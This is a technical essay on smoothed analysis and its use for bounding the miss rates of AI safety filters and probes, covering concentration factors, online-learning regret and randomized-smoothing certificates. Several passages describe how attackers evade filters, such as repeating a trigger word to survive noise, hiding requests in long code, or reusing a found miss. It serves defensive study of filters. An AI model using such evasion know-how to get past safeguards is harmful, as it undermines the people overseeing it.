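Some problems stay hard under noise because the noise leaves the answer unchanged. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. Two trips of different length then differ by at least 1. If there are 1,000 cities and noise changes each distance by less than 0.0005, the length of a whole trip changes by less than 0.5. The noise therefore can't make a longer trip shorter than one that was originally shorter, and the best trip in the noisy problem is also a best trip in the original. *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) extends this argument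 to a broad class of optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables that are hard even when the numbers in them are small.

Two-player games are a harder case. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Finding an equilibrium is hard in the worst case but easy for random games, so experts expected noise to help. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) ruled out a fast smoothed algorithm for noise that shrinks as the game grows, unless every problem in the class PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. The result left open whether a fast algorithm exists for noise of a constant size.

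*Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) proved that small constant noise doesn't help either, under much the same assumption. The proof takes a hard game and replaces each number in its payoff table with a large block of copies. If both players spread their choices over many actions, the noise in each block averages out. Averaging over a block of a million entries shrinks the noise by a factor of about 1,000 and leaves the copied number unchanged.

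However, the players might settle on a few actions where the noise happens to favour them, and such equilibria are easy to find. To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues add a random game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A pair of actions that is unusually good for one player is then unusually bad for the other, so no equilibrium can rest on a few actions. The repetition keeps the game hard even when the noise is much larger than the payoffs that make it hard.

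The general theory of smoothed complexity is still at an early stage. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (Bläser and Manthey, 2012) defined classes of problems that are easy or hard after smoothing. In its version of smoothing, the adversary picks a probability distribution over inputs, with a cap on the probability of any one string. The paper also identified the first problems that are as hard as any in its smoothed counterpart of NP. Boodaghians and colleagues note that hardness results of this kind remain rare compared with algorithms that are fast after smoothing.

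### Does the noise describe anything real?

Bach and Huiberts are also among the sharpest critics of smoothed analysis as an explanation. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) accept the theorems but argue that their noise doesn't correspond to anything in the programs people solve. They find a problem with each of three things the noise might stand for: the isolation of bad inputs, rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and errors in measured data.

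They object to the first reading because real linear programs are sparse. Fewer than 0.1% of the entries in a typical matrix are non-zero, since a limit on one machine's hours doesn't involve most of a factory's products. Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. The known bad inputs are sparse too, so the theorems compare them with dense neighbours that no user would submit. The theorems don't show whether bad inputs are isolated among sparse programs.

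Spielman and Teng had seen this weakness in 2004 and proposed adding noise only to the non-zero entries. Bach and colleagues show that the repair fails for at least one pivot rule, using the program that Klee and Minty built. It maximises $x_d$ subject to $0 \le x_1 \le 1$ and

$$\tfrac14\, x_{j-1} \;\le\; x_j \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac14\, x_{j-1} \qquad \text{for } j = 2, \dots, d.$$

Each limit involves at most two variables, so the matrix is mostly zeros. The polyhedron is a slightly squashed cube with $2^d$ corners, and Bland's rule, which takes the improving move with the lowest index, follows an exponentially long path over them. The proof still works if 1/4 is replaced by any value between 0 and 1/2, even a different value in each limit. The path therefore stays exponentially long under small random changes to the non-zero entries, even if the changes do not shrink as $d$ grows. This example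 rules out a general theorem for sparse noise, although another pivot rule might still do well. Nobody has proposed a different smoothed model for sparse programs.

The second reading, which treats the noise as rounding error, conflicts with advice from solver companies. They tell users to enter data as precisely as possible, because badly rounded numbers can make harmless constraints nearly singular and slow the solver down. But the bounds in smoothed analysis improve as the noise grows, which would suggest that careless rounding helps.

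Bach and colleagues argue against the third reading, that the noise represents measurement error, by citing a standard test problem called PILOT4. One of its constraints requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405, with coefficients such as $-15.79081$ and $717.562256$ that look like noisy measurements. If each of these coefficients changes independently by as little as 0.1%, the original solution misses the requirement by an average of 150% of the required value, or about 35 units. The people who wrote the problem presumably meant it to be useful, so the coefficients must be accurate and related to one another in ways that independent noise destroys.

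This leaves $\sigma$ without a settled meaning. Defenders of the theory can switch readings when someone objects, which Bach and colleagues consider a weakness in a scientific theory. In their view, the assumptions in smoothed analysis were chosen to simplify the mathematics, and nobody can trace them to observations. The criticism seems right about simplex. It matters less for the narrower claim that bad inputs stop being bad after small changes, because the theorems show that even the Klee–Minty program loses its long path when noise can make its zero entries nonzero and the algorithm uses the shadow vertex rule.

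### Analysis "by the book"

Bach and colleagues propose an alternative with three phases that must be done in order. Researchers first find out how people implement the algorithm and what inputs they give it. They turn those observations into mathematical assumptions, and only then try to prove a bound. This order rules out the common habit of proving a bound in terms of whatever quantity makes the proof work and then looking for reasons why that quantity should be small.

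For the simplex method, they read the source code of two open solvers and the manuals of two commercial ones, and interviewed developers. They found that every major solver already adds noise. Solvers accept answers that violate a limit by up to a small tolerance, often $10^{-6}$, which lets them randomly shift the bounds $b$ or the objective $c$ by a similar amount before they start. Developers knew from experience that this makes solvers faster but had no theory to explain it.

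The new analysis therefore puts noise on $b$ and leaves $A$ alone, so sparse matrices stay sparse. The expected number of steps is at most of order

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(n)\;w}{\eta}\;\ln\!\Big(\frac{d\,V \ln n}{\eta\,\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $w$ is the average width of the polyhedron, $\eta$ is the size of the random shifts, and $V/\delta$ is the ratio of the objective's largest value to its required precision. The tolerance fixes $\eta$, and anyone can estimate $w$ for a given program. Bach and colleagues estimated it for two collections of test problems. In one, most widths were below that of a cube with sides of length 1. In the other, they were often larger but seldom above a million.

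For 100 variables, 1,000 limits, the width of a unit cube and $V/\delta$ of a million, the formula gives about 100 million steps, again without constant factors, which is still far more than solvers need. The model also assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule, which is not the most used variant, as Spielman admitted in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview. The model's advantage over the older theorems is that a sceptic can check each assumption against a solver's code or a collection of problems.

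Huiberts also concludes from the disproof of the Hirsch conjecture that the noise in real solvers provably speeds them up, because a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot always be fast, while one that shifts the bounds within a tolerance can.

### From running times to a filter's mistakes

Replacing $R(u)$ with a function that is 1 when the filter misses and 0 otherwise turns the definition into the smoothed guarantee for a safety filter. Because this function is never larger than 1, a few enormous values can no longer dominate the average, which makes some of the mathematics easier.

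But a useful bound is harder to get for a filter than for a running time. A proof that overstates the number of k-means rounds by a factor of $10^{145}$ can still show that the number grows polynomially rather than exponentially. If a filter's true miss rate is 1%, overstating it by a factor of 100 gives a bound of 100%, which is useless. A useful guarantee for a filter would therefore depend on the constants and exponents, which this literature usually doesn't optimize.

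An unlucky draw of noise also has different consequences for a filter than for a program's running time. If a program runs too long, the user can stop it, add fresh noise and try again. If each run has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance of two slow runs in a row is one in 10,000. With a filter, the attacker tries again, and the owner may never notice a miss.

There is also no theorem that a filter's mistakes form thin sets. Spielman and Teng could derive thinness from the algebra of nearly singular matrices because the simplex method has a short, exact definition. The inputs a filter misses depend on its training, and they may include whole kinds of input, such as requests buried in long stretches of code. The bound must therefore come from another source, such as a measured average error combined with a limit on how precisely the attacker can choose the input. Attempts to extend smoothed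 analysis to classifiers get the bound from tests of the filter on noisy copies of the input.

The largest change in applying smoothed analysis to safety filters is who writes the input. Spielman said in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum interview that the idea began with the thought that inputs might not come from an adversary trying to defeat the algorithm. The analysis takes the maximum over $u$ because the source of the inputs is unknown. Nobody who submits a linear program wants it to run slowly or tries to remove the measurement errors that might speed it up. An attacker, however, wants the filter to fail and will avoid the noise if possible, for example by typing an exact string.

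Noise that the defender adds is harder to avoid, but the attacker can choose inputs that still work despite it. Suppose a filter wrongly allows any request that contains a certain eight-letter word, and the defender randomly alters 5% of the characters. One copy of the word stays intact 66% of the time. If the attacker writes the word five times, at least one copy stays intact 99.6% of the time. The hard games of Boodaghians and colleagues stay hard under noise for a similar reason. An attacker may also look for features that the noise doesn't change, just as noise on the nonzero entries of the Klee–Minty program leaves its zeros unchanged. For example, no amount of misspelling would change a word order that fools the filter.

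A developer following standard practice would study recorded attacks before choosing a perturbation model. Deciding how much noise to add would still be harder than it is for a solver. A solver may shift a bound by $10^{-6}$ because its users accept any answer within that tolerance. Requests have no comparable tolerance, because changing one word can turn a permitted question into a forbidden one.

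## Attackers who cannot aim precisely

A developer can test a filter on harmful requests from a base distribution $D$ and measure how often it misses them. To say anything about an attacker, the developer also needs a limit on how far the attacker's requests can depart from $D$. Learning theorists use a limit of this kind in their version of smoothed analysis. The attacker may send inputs from any distribution $Q$ that satisfies

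$$Q(A) \le C \cdot D(A) \quad \text{for every event } A.$$

An event is any set of inputs, such as "requests written in Welsh" or "requests that the filter misses". The concentration factor $C$ is the most by which the attacker can multiply the base probability of any event. If $C = 1$, the attacker can only sample from $D$. As $C$ grows, the attacker can put more probability on a few chosen inputs. Learning theorists usually write $C$ as $1/\sigma$, but this $\sigma$ is not a noise level.

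Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) show in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that when the base distribution is uniform over a finite set, every permitted $Q$ is a mixture of simple attacks. In each simple attack, the attacker picks a set of inputs that holds at least $1/C$ of the base probability and then draws from it at random. So an attacker with $C = 100$ can study the filter in full and pick the most promising 1% of the base distribution, but cannot choose which input in that 1% the filter receives.

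### From an average error to a bound on attacks

Let $p = D(M)$ be the filter's miss probability on the base distribution. The miss region $M$ is itself an event, so the definition immediately gives

$$Q(M) \le C\,p.$$

This is the transfer bound. To apply it, the developer needs to know only the base probability of $M$, which tests can estimate, and not where $M$ is or what shape it has. The bound holds even if the attacker knows $M$ exactly.

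The bound extends to $T$ attempts, even if the attacker chooses a new $Q$ each time after seeing all the filter's earlier decisions. Whatever happened before, the next attempt gets through with probability at most $Cp$. Expected values add up, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of misses in } T \text{ attempts}] \le C\,p\,T.$$

If a filter has $p = 10^{-6}$ and an attacker has $C = 100$, each attempt succeeds with probability at most one in 10,000, and a hundred attempts produce at most 0.01 misses on average. This bound, $CpT$ for $T$ attempts, also limits the chance of at least one miss. It reaches 1 at $T = 1/(Cp) = 10{,}000$, and from there on it no longer constrains that chance. A slightly tighter bound, $1 - (1 - Cp)^T$, always stays below 1, but it is already 63% at 10,000 attempts.

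| Concentration factor $C$ | Limit on one attempt, for $p = 10^{-6}$ | Attempts until $CpT$ reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 |

The bound on a single attempt is the best possible unless we know more about the attacker. If $Cp \le 1$, an attacker who knows $M$ can succeed with probability exactly $Cp$ by making every input in $M$ $C$ times as likely and all other inputs less likely.

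An attacker who aims very imprecisely can still have a large $C$ if they aim at inputs the developer hardly tested. In the toy filter from the start, the gap had base probability 0.001. An attacker whose number lands in a window of width 0.1 has $C = 10$ against the uniform base, so the bound is 1%, which matches the smoothed error calculated there. In the variant, the filter missed everything from 0.9 to 1.0, and only 0.1% of the base distribution fell in that range. The attacker's window is just as wide, but their number now always lands in a region with base probability 0.001, so $C$ is 1,000 and the bound is 100%, which again matches the actual error.

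### Keeping the best of many drafts

Suppose an attacker draws $T$ independent drafts from $D$, ranks them by any rule at all, perhaps the score from a private copy of the filter, and sends only the best one. The chosen draft can lie in a set $A$ only if at least one of the $T$ drafts does. Therefore

$$Q(A) \le 1 - (1 - D(A))^T \le T \cdot D(A),$$

and the attacker has a concentration factor of at most $T$. No smaller factor works for every ranking. If the drafts are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and the attacker keeps the largest, its density is $T x^{T-1}$, which rises to exactly $T$ at $x = 1$. So $C = T$.

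In practice, $C$ can therefore be read as the number of drafts an attacker writes for each request sent. With $p = 10^{-6}$, an attacker who sends 10,000 requests, each the best of 100 drafts, has at most a 63% chance of getting one through. That attacker has written a million drafts, and sending a million random requests would also give a 63% chance of at least one miss. Selecting in private doesn't make each draft more productive, but it means the developer sees only 10,000 of the million drafts.

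### Filters that keep learning

The transfer bound concerns a filter that stays the same. Developers retrain their filters as attacks come in, and the theory for this case is called online learning. In each round the attacker picks a distribution, chance produces an input from it, the filter predicts whether the input is harmful, and then the filter learns the true answer, called the label. The usual measure of success is regret. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible rules, it is

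$$\text{Regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t \ne y_t] \;-\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[h(x_t) \ne y_t]\Big],$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the filter's prediction in round $t$ and $y_t$ is the true label. In words, regret is the number of mistakes the filter makes beyond those of the best single rule in $\mathcal{H}$, which one can identify only afterwards. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the filter's error rate approaches or beats that of the best rule.

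How hard this is depends on $\mathcal{H}$. Thresholds on a line are a simple example. Suppose $x$ between 0 and 1 describes how much practical detail a request asks for, and each rule blocks everything above some value $\theta$. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a rule can block or allow any one input, but no threshold blocks 0.3 and allows 0.6. When inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, the regret for a class of VC dimension $d$ is at most about $\sqrt{Td}$.

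A filter cannot learn even a threshold if an attacker can choose exact inputs. The attacker sends 0.5 and gives it whichever label the filter did not predict. If that label is "harmless", the true threshold must be higher, so the attacker sends 0.75 next, and so on. Each label halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, but some threshold always fits every label so far. A filter without randomness is wrong in every round, and one that guesses at random is wrong half the time.

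The Littlestone dimension measures how long the attacker can continue this. It is the depth of the deepest tree of inputs in which each input depends on the labels so far and every path fits some rule in the class. It is $\log_2 n$ for thresholds on $n$ evenly spaced points and infinite for thresholds on the whole interval.

The attacker needs more precision each round, though. After 20 rounds the interval is less than a millionth wide. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, observed that an attacker with bounded density cannot keep aiming more precisely. With $C = 10{,}000$ and a uniform base, the attacker has to spread each input over a total width of at least 0.0001. After 14 halvings the interval is narrower than this, so the attacker can no longer be sure of hitting it.

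Their 2021 paper turned this observation into a general theorem. For any class of VC dimension $d$, some learning algorithm has regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{TC}{d}\Big)} + d\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{TC}{d}\Big),$$

which people often shorten to $\sqrt{Td \ln C}$. Haghtalab and colleagues also constructed classes for which every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{Td\ln(C/d)}$, so there is little room to improve the theorem. It covers adaptive attackers, who choose each distribution after seeing all earlier inputs and predictions. Whether VC dimension was enough against such attackers had been an open question since 2011. The 2020 paper had covered them only with a different measure of complexity, which can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small.

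### Hiding the attacker's inputs in a crowd

Adaptive attackers are hard to analyze because their inputs depend on one another, and classical learning theory relies on independence. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty restore independence with a coupling, which means generating two random processes together to compare them draw by draw.

Suppose that in some round the attacker wants a random input from a set $S$ with base probability $1/C$. Draw $k$ independent inputs from $D$. If any of them land in $S$, pick one of those at random and treat it as the attacker's input. If none do, draw the attacker's input from $S$ separately. Either way, the attacker's input has exactly the distribution the attacker wanted, while the $k$ draws are ordinary samples from $D$ that do not depend on $S$. The attacker's input fails to be among them with probability only $(1 - 1/C)^k$. Repeat this in every round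 with fresh draws, and all $T$ of the attacker's inputs lie in a crowd of $kT$ independent samples with probability at least

$$1 - T\,(1 - 1/C)^k.$$

With $C = 100$ and 1,000 rounds, $k = 1{,}146$ makes this 99%. The thousand attacks are then among about 1.15 million independent samples. The earlier calculation showed that picking from $T$ drafts gives $C = T$. Roughly the converse is also true, because someone picking from a few times $C$ drafts can do almost anything that an attacker with factor $C$ can.

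The learning algorithm replaces $\mathcal{H}$ with a finite list of rules, chosen so that every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ has a stand-in on the list that disagrees with it on only a tiny share of $D$. It then gives more weight to the rules that have made fewer mistakes. This could fail if the attacker sends many inputs on which the best rule and its stand-in disagree. But adding inputs to a collection never lowers the number of disagreements in it, so the number among the attacker's inputs is at most the number in the whole crowd. Because the crowd's inputs are independent, classical theory shows that the crowd's total is small.

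### Enormous concentration factors

The logarithm in the regret bound matters because $C$ can be astronomically large. Suppose an input consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ blurs each number after the attacker has chosen it. The noise has a peak density of $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) \approx 3.99$ in each coordinate, and the factors multiply, as Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025) calculate in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*:

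$$C \approx 3.99^{100} \approx 10^{60}.$$

Some of the noisy inputs fall outside the unit cube, and a base distribution wide enough to include them makes $C$ even larger. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning with Simulators* that if the centre of the Gaussian is unknown, the factor grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, whatever fixed base is chosen.

The transfer bound is useless here, because guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% would require an average error below $10^{-62}$, which no test could establish. The regret bound depends on $C$ only through its logarithm, which is about 138 for $C = 10^{60}$. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, regret is of order 14,000 extra mistakes for $C = 10{,}000$ and 39,000 for $C = 10^{60}$.

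However, the logarithmic dependence on $C$ comes with two conditions, one of which is enough computing power. The algorithm behind the theorem keeps a weight for every rule on its list. For $d = 10$, $C = 10{,}000$ and a million rounds, the standard estimate of the list's length is above $10^{80}$. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, designed an algorithm that only has to retrain once per round. It trains on the past inputs mixed with invented ones, which stand in for the unknown future. The invented inputs are drawn from the base distribution and labeled at random. The algorithm's regret grows with a power of $C$, and they proved that some such growth is unavoidable for fast algorithms, because any algorithm that takes far fewer than $\sqrt{dC}$ steps has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\sqrt{dC}}$. For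 $d = 10$ and $C = 10^{60}$, $\sqrt{dC}$ is about $3 \times 10^{30}$ steps.

The other condition is that the learner must know the base distribution. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gives an algorithm that does not need this knowledge and has regret of about $\sqrt{TdC}$. The paper also gives a lower bound with explicit constants, under which, for some class with $d = 10$, an attacker with $C = 10{,}000$ can force any algorithm to make an average of at least 26,000 mistakes in a million rounds, even though one rule in the class makes none. With $C = 10^{60}$, the attacker can force a mistake in one round out of 24.

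No fast algorithm was known for an unknown base distribution and arbitrary labels until October 2026, when Voitovych, Block and colleagues showed in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* that a simple one works. In each round, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weight of every past example and retrains once. It doesn't need to know $D$, $C$ or $T$ in advance.

| What the learner has | Order of regret | $C = 10{,}000$ | $C = 10^{60}$ |
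|---|---|---|---|
| Known base, unlimited computation | $\sqrt{Td\ln(TC/d)}$ | 14,000 | 39,000 |
| Known base, fast algorithm | $\sqrt{Td\sqrt{C}}$ | 32,000 | more than $T$ |
| Unknown base, unlimited computation | $\sqrt{TdC}$ | 316,000 | more than $T$ |
| Unknown base, fast algorithm | $d\sqrt{TC}$ | 1,000,000 | more than $T$ |

The figures are for $d = 10$ and a million rounds. They leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so they only indicate how the bounds scale. For example, the figure for Blanchard's bound omits a factor of $(\ln T)^{5/2}$, which is about 700 for a million rounds, enough to make the bound vacuous.

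### The weakest limit that still permits learning

A fixed multiple $C$ is a stricter limit than learning requires. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, replace it with a function. Their condition is

$$Q(A) \le \rho(D(A)) \quad \text{for every event } A,$$

where $\rho(z)$ shrinks to 0 as $z$ does. Bounded density is the special case $\rho(z) = Cz$. An attacker on the unit interval whose density is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ has no finite $C$, because the density is infinite at 0, but satisfies the condition with $\rho(z) = \sqrt{z}$. The transfer bound becomes $\rho(p)$, so a filter with $p = 10^{-6}$ misses this attacker's requests at most one time in a thousand.

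Blanchard and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient. If the attacker's permitted distributions satisfy it for some $D$ and $\rho$, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable, even by an algorithm that doesn't know which distributions the attacker may use. If they don't satisfy it, there is a class no more complicated than thresholds that no algorithm can reliably learn, even when one of the rules in the class is always right.

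The proof that the condition is necessary reuses the halving game. When the condition fails, there are infinitely many separate regions, each of which the attacker can hit with at least some fixed probability $\epsilon$. The attacker arranges these regions in order along a line and plays the game with regions in place of exact numbers, which forces the learner to make mistakes in a fixed fraction of the rounds forever. So an attacker can defeat a learner without being able to hit single points.

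Blanchard and colleagues measure this ability by counting the separate regions the attacker can hit with probability at least $\epsilon$. They call this count the fragmentation number, $N(\epsilon)$. For a bounded-density attacker, it is at most $C/\epsilon$, since each region must have base probability at least $\epsilon/C$. When the learner knows the permitted distributions, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{Td\ln(T N(\epsilon))} + \epsilon T$ for the best choice of $\epsilon$, so the count again enters through a logarithm.

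The earlier paper *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) examines what learning a particular class of rules requires, and its result for linear rules applies to linear probes. Linear rules are learnable exactly when thresholds are learnable along every direction, so the attacker's inputs need to be spread out only along each direction separately. In the example with 100 coordinates, the Gaussian noise has a factor of between 4 and 40 along any one direction, if the base is uniform along that line, compared with $10^{60}$ for the whole space. This helps a probe that keeps learning, but it does not improve the transfer bound for a fixed probe, because the harmful inputs that a probe allows can form a region of any shape.

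### An easier comparison in place of a weaker attacker

Montasser and colleagues drop the limit on the attacker altogether and change what the learner has to match. In the ordinary definition of regret, the learner competes with the best rule's actual mistakes. In theirs, a rule also gets a mistake whenever it would mislabel any input within a distance $\gamma$ of the real one:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{z \,:\, \text{dist}(z, x_t) \le \gamma} \mathbf{1}[h(z) \ne y_t].$$

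The attacker may now send any exact input. If $N$ balls of radius $\gamma$ cover the space of inputs, the learner makes at most $\sqrt{Td\ln(eN/d)}$ more mistakes than this benchmark. For some classes, no algorithm can do much better. The algorithm moves each input to a nearby point on a finite grid and learns which rules do well on the grid. For thresholds on the unit interval with $\gamma = 0.01$, 50 balls are enough, so the learner makes at most about 2,200 extra mistakes in a million rounds.

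The guarantee can be weak because the benchmark may itself make many mistakes. Suppose the attacker sends only requests within 0.01 of the true threshold, half of them on each side. The true rule is then counted as wrong in every round. A threshold far enough away to treat all these requests alike is counted as wrong in half of the rounds, and no threshold does better. A learner that tosses a coin therefore satisfies the guarantee. Attackers have good reason to send such requests, since a filter is most likely to be wrong near the line between what the policy allows and what it forbids.

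Another of their benchmarks evaluates each rule on inputs with Gaussian noise added. The learner can match it by adding the noise itself and running an algorithm for bounded-density attackers. The factor of $10^{60}$ does little harm here, because the learner chose the noise and therefore knows a suitable base distribution. The drawback is that the rules it competes with must also work on noisy inputs.

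### What factor do real attackers have?

Test results can give a lower bound on $C$ but not an upper bound. $C$ is at least $Q(A)/D(A)$ for any event $A$, such as a miss by the filter. The Gemini probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of those inside very long code, so if short attacks are the base distribution, $C$ is at least $99.1/13.7$, or about 7, for an attacker who uses long code. The true value is probably far greater, since a distribution of short prompts contains practically no long ones. Showing that $C$ is at most 100 would require ruling out every event that the attacker makes more than 100 times as likely, including events too rare to appear in any test set. The assumption is therefore hard to check, except where the way an attack works implies a value of $C$, as with the best of $T$ drafts.

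An attacker trying to get past an output filter works through a model that picks its words partly at random, but can still make a particular long answer much more likely, because small changes in word probabilities multiply. If a prompt makes every word of a 500-word answer 10% more likely than under the base distribution, that answer becomes about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times as likely ($1.1^{500}$). Broad features of the answer, such as its topic, may change much less. If a filter's misses depended only on such features, the effective factor would be smaller, but we can't assume this without examining the misses.

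An attack string that someone has published is the clearest failure. Whoever copies it sends one exact input with certainty, so $Q$ puts all its probability on a single point $x$, and the definition requires

$$C \ge \frac{1}{D(\{x\})}.$$

Suppose an attacker always sends the same string $x$. If $D$ gives $x$ no probability, no finite $C$ is enough. If $D$ gives $x$ positive probability, $C$ must be at least $1/D(\{x\})$. When the filter misses $x$, $p$ is at least $D(\{x\})$, so $Cp$ is at least 1 and the transfer bound is vacuous, as it should be for an attack that always works. The same problem arises when an attacker finds a miss by random search and reuses it. The bound $CpT$ may hold up to the first success, but it doesn't cover copies of that success.

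An attacker who can choose exact strings is less of a problem for a filter that keeps learning. There are about $10^{395}$ strings of 200 printable characters, so even an attacker who can type any of them has a finite $C$ relative to the uniform distribution over all of them, and its logarithm is only about 911. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 96,000, or just under 10% of the rounds, even though only the attacker's message length is restricted. No computer could run the algorithm that achieves this bound, but the calculation suggests that low regret is a rather undemanding goal if it can be achieved against an attacker with perfect aim.

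Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues give the learner a simulator, which produces likely future inputs from the history so far. In place of $C$, they measure the simulator's quality by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between true and simulated probabilities. Regret is then at most of order $\sqrt{Td(1 + \mathrm{KL})}$. Because the divergence is an average, a few inputs with enormous ratios raise it less than they raise $C$. Language models could conceivably serve as such simulators for text. However, the result assumes that the inputs come from a process that doesn't react to the learner, and that the rule for labelling them is fixed in advance. These assumptions could fit ordinary users whose habits drift over time, but not an attacker who watches what the filter blocks and adjusts.

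### Early misses and missing labels

Regret adds up mistakes over a whole sequence, regardless of when they happen. A filter with a regret of 14,000 in a million rounds may make all 14,000 extra mistakes at the start, and if one of them lets through instructions for a biological weapon, later accuracy doesn't undo the harm. The definition also counts a miss and a false alarm equally, although developers weight them very differently. And it compares the filter only with the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$, so if every rule in the class misses a tenth of the attacks, a filter with zero regret may miss a tenth too.

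This early period can be long. A probe that weighs 5,000 activations and has an adjustable threshold has a VC dimension of 5,001. For $C = 100$, again ignoring constants, the leading term of the regret bound falls below 1% of the number of rounds only after about 830 million rounds. Real probes learn from far fewer examples, so the bound is probably very pessimistic for them, in which case something other than the theorem explains why they work.

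All of these theorems also assume that the learner receives the true label after every round, but a deployed filter does not. Reviewers can correct false alarms by checking the blocked requests, but the misses are among the allowed requests and look like ordinary traffic. If reviewers check one allowed request in a thousand at random, they will not see 99.9% of the misses. The attacker knows which attempts worked but has no reason to report them.

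The transfer bound requires labels only for the test set, which makes it the more practical of the two guarantees when $C$ is small. But to show with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $10^{-6}$, a developer needs a test set of about three million harmful requests drawn from $D$, and the filter has to block every one.

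## Randomized smoothing, in which the defender adds the noise

The bounds for imprecise attackers depend on a concentration factor that tests cannot bound from above. Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that closed the gap in the toy filter, avoids this problem because the defender supplies the noise. A developer can use the share of copies that get each label to compute a certified radius, the size of the largest change that provably does not alter the decision.

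The standard version adds Gaussian noise, so the input has to be a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and text needs a different calculation. The standard version measures the size of a change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Most later work uses the procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For a filter $f$ and a harmful image $x$, it goes as follows:

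1. Make $n$ copies of $x$ and add fresh Gaussian noise with noise level $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run $f$ on all the copies and count how many it blocks. Call this number $k$.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on $p_A$, the true probability that $f$ blocks a noisy copy.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above 1/2, return "block" with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

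The third step uses a Clopper–Pearson interval. The lower bound $\underline{p}$ is the value of $p_A$ at which $k or more of the $n$ copies would be blocked with probability exactly $\alpha$, usually 0.001. If the true $p_A$ were lower, a count as high as $k$ would be even less likely, so the procedure overstates $p_A$ at most one time in a thousand. With more than two labels, Cohen and colleagues first guess the leading label from a separate batch of 100 copies.

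With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326$, or about 1.16. A developer who doesn't know $p_A$ must use a lower bound on it, which gives a smaller radius. If the filter blocks 9,900 of 10,000 copies, the lower bound is about 98.65% and the radius is 1.11. If it blocks 99 of 100, the bound is 91.1% and the radius is 0.67. A change of size 1.0 can move one pixel through all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

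### Why the worst classifier is a half-space

Let $g(x)$ be the probability that $f$ blocks a noisy copy of $x$, so that $g(x) = p_A$. An attacker replaces $x$ with $x + \delta$, which moves the centre of the noise. The certificate has to bound $g(x + \delta)$ from below using no information about $f$ except $p_A$. The bound therefore comes from the worst case among all classifiers that block a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies around $x$, which is the classifier that blocks the smallest share around $x + \delta$.

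A noisy copy $z$ can arise from either centre, and the ratio of the two probability densities is

$$\frac{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x+\delta}{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x} = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The worst classifier blocks the points where this ratio is lowest, adding points until their total probability around $x$ reaches $p_A$. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. If a classifier blocked some points with a high ratio and allowed some with a low one, swapping sets of equal probability around $x$ would lower the blocked probability around $x + \delta$ without changing it around $x$.

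The ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore blocks everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, which is a half-space. In that one direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. Moving the centre towards it by $\|\delta\|$ gives

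$$g(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

A majority vote blocks as long as the right-hand side exceeds 1/2, that is, as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

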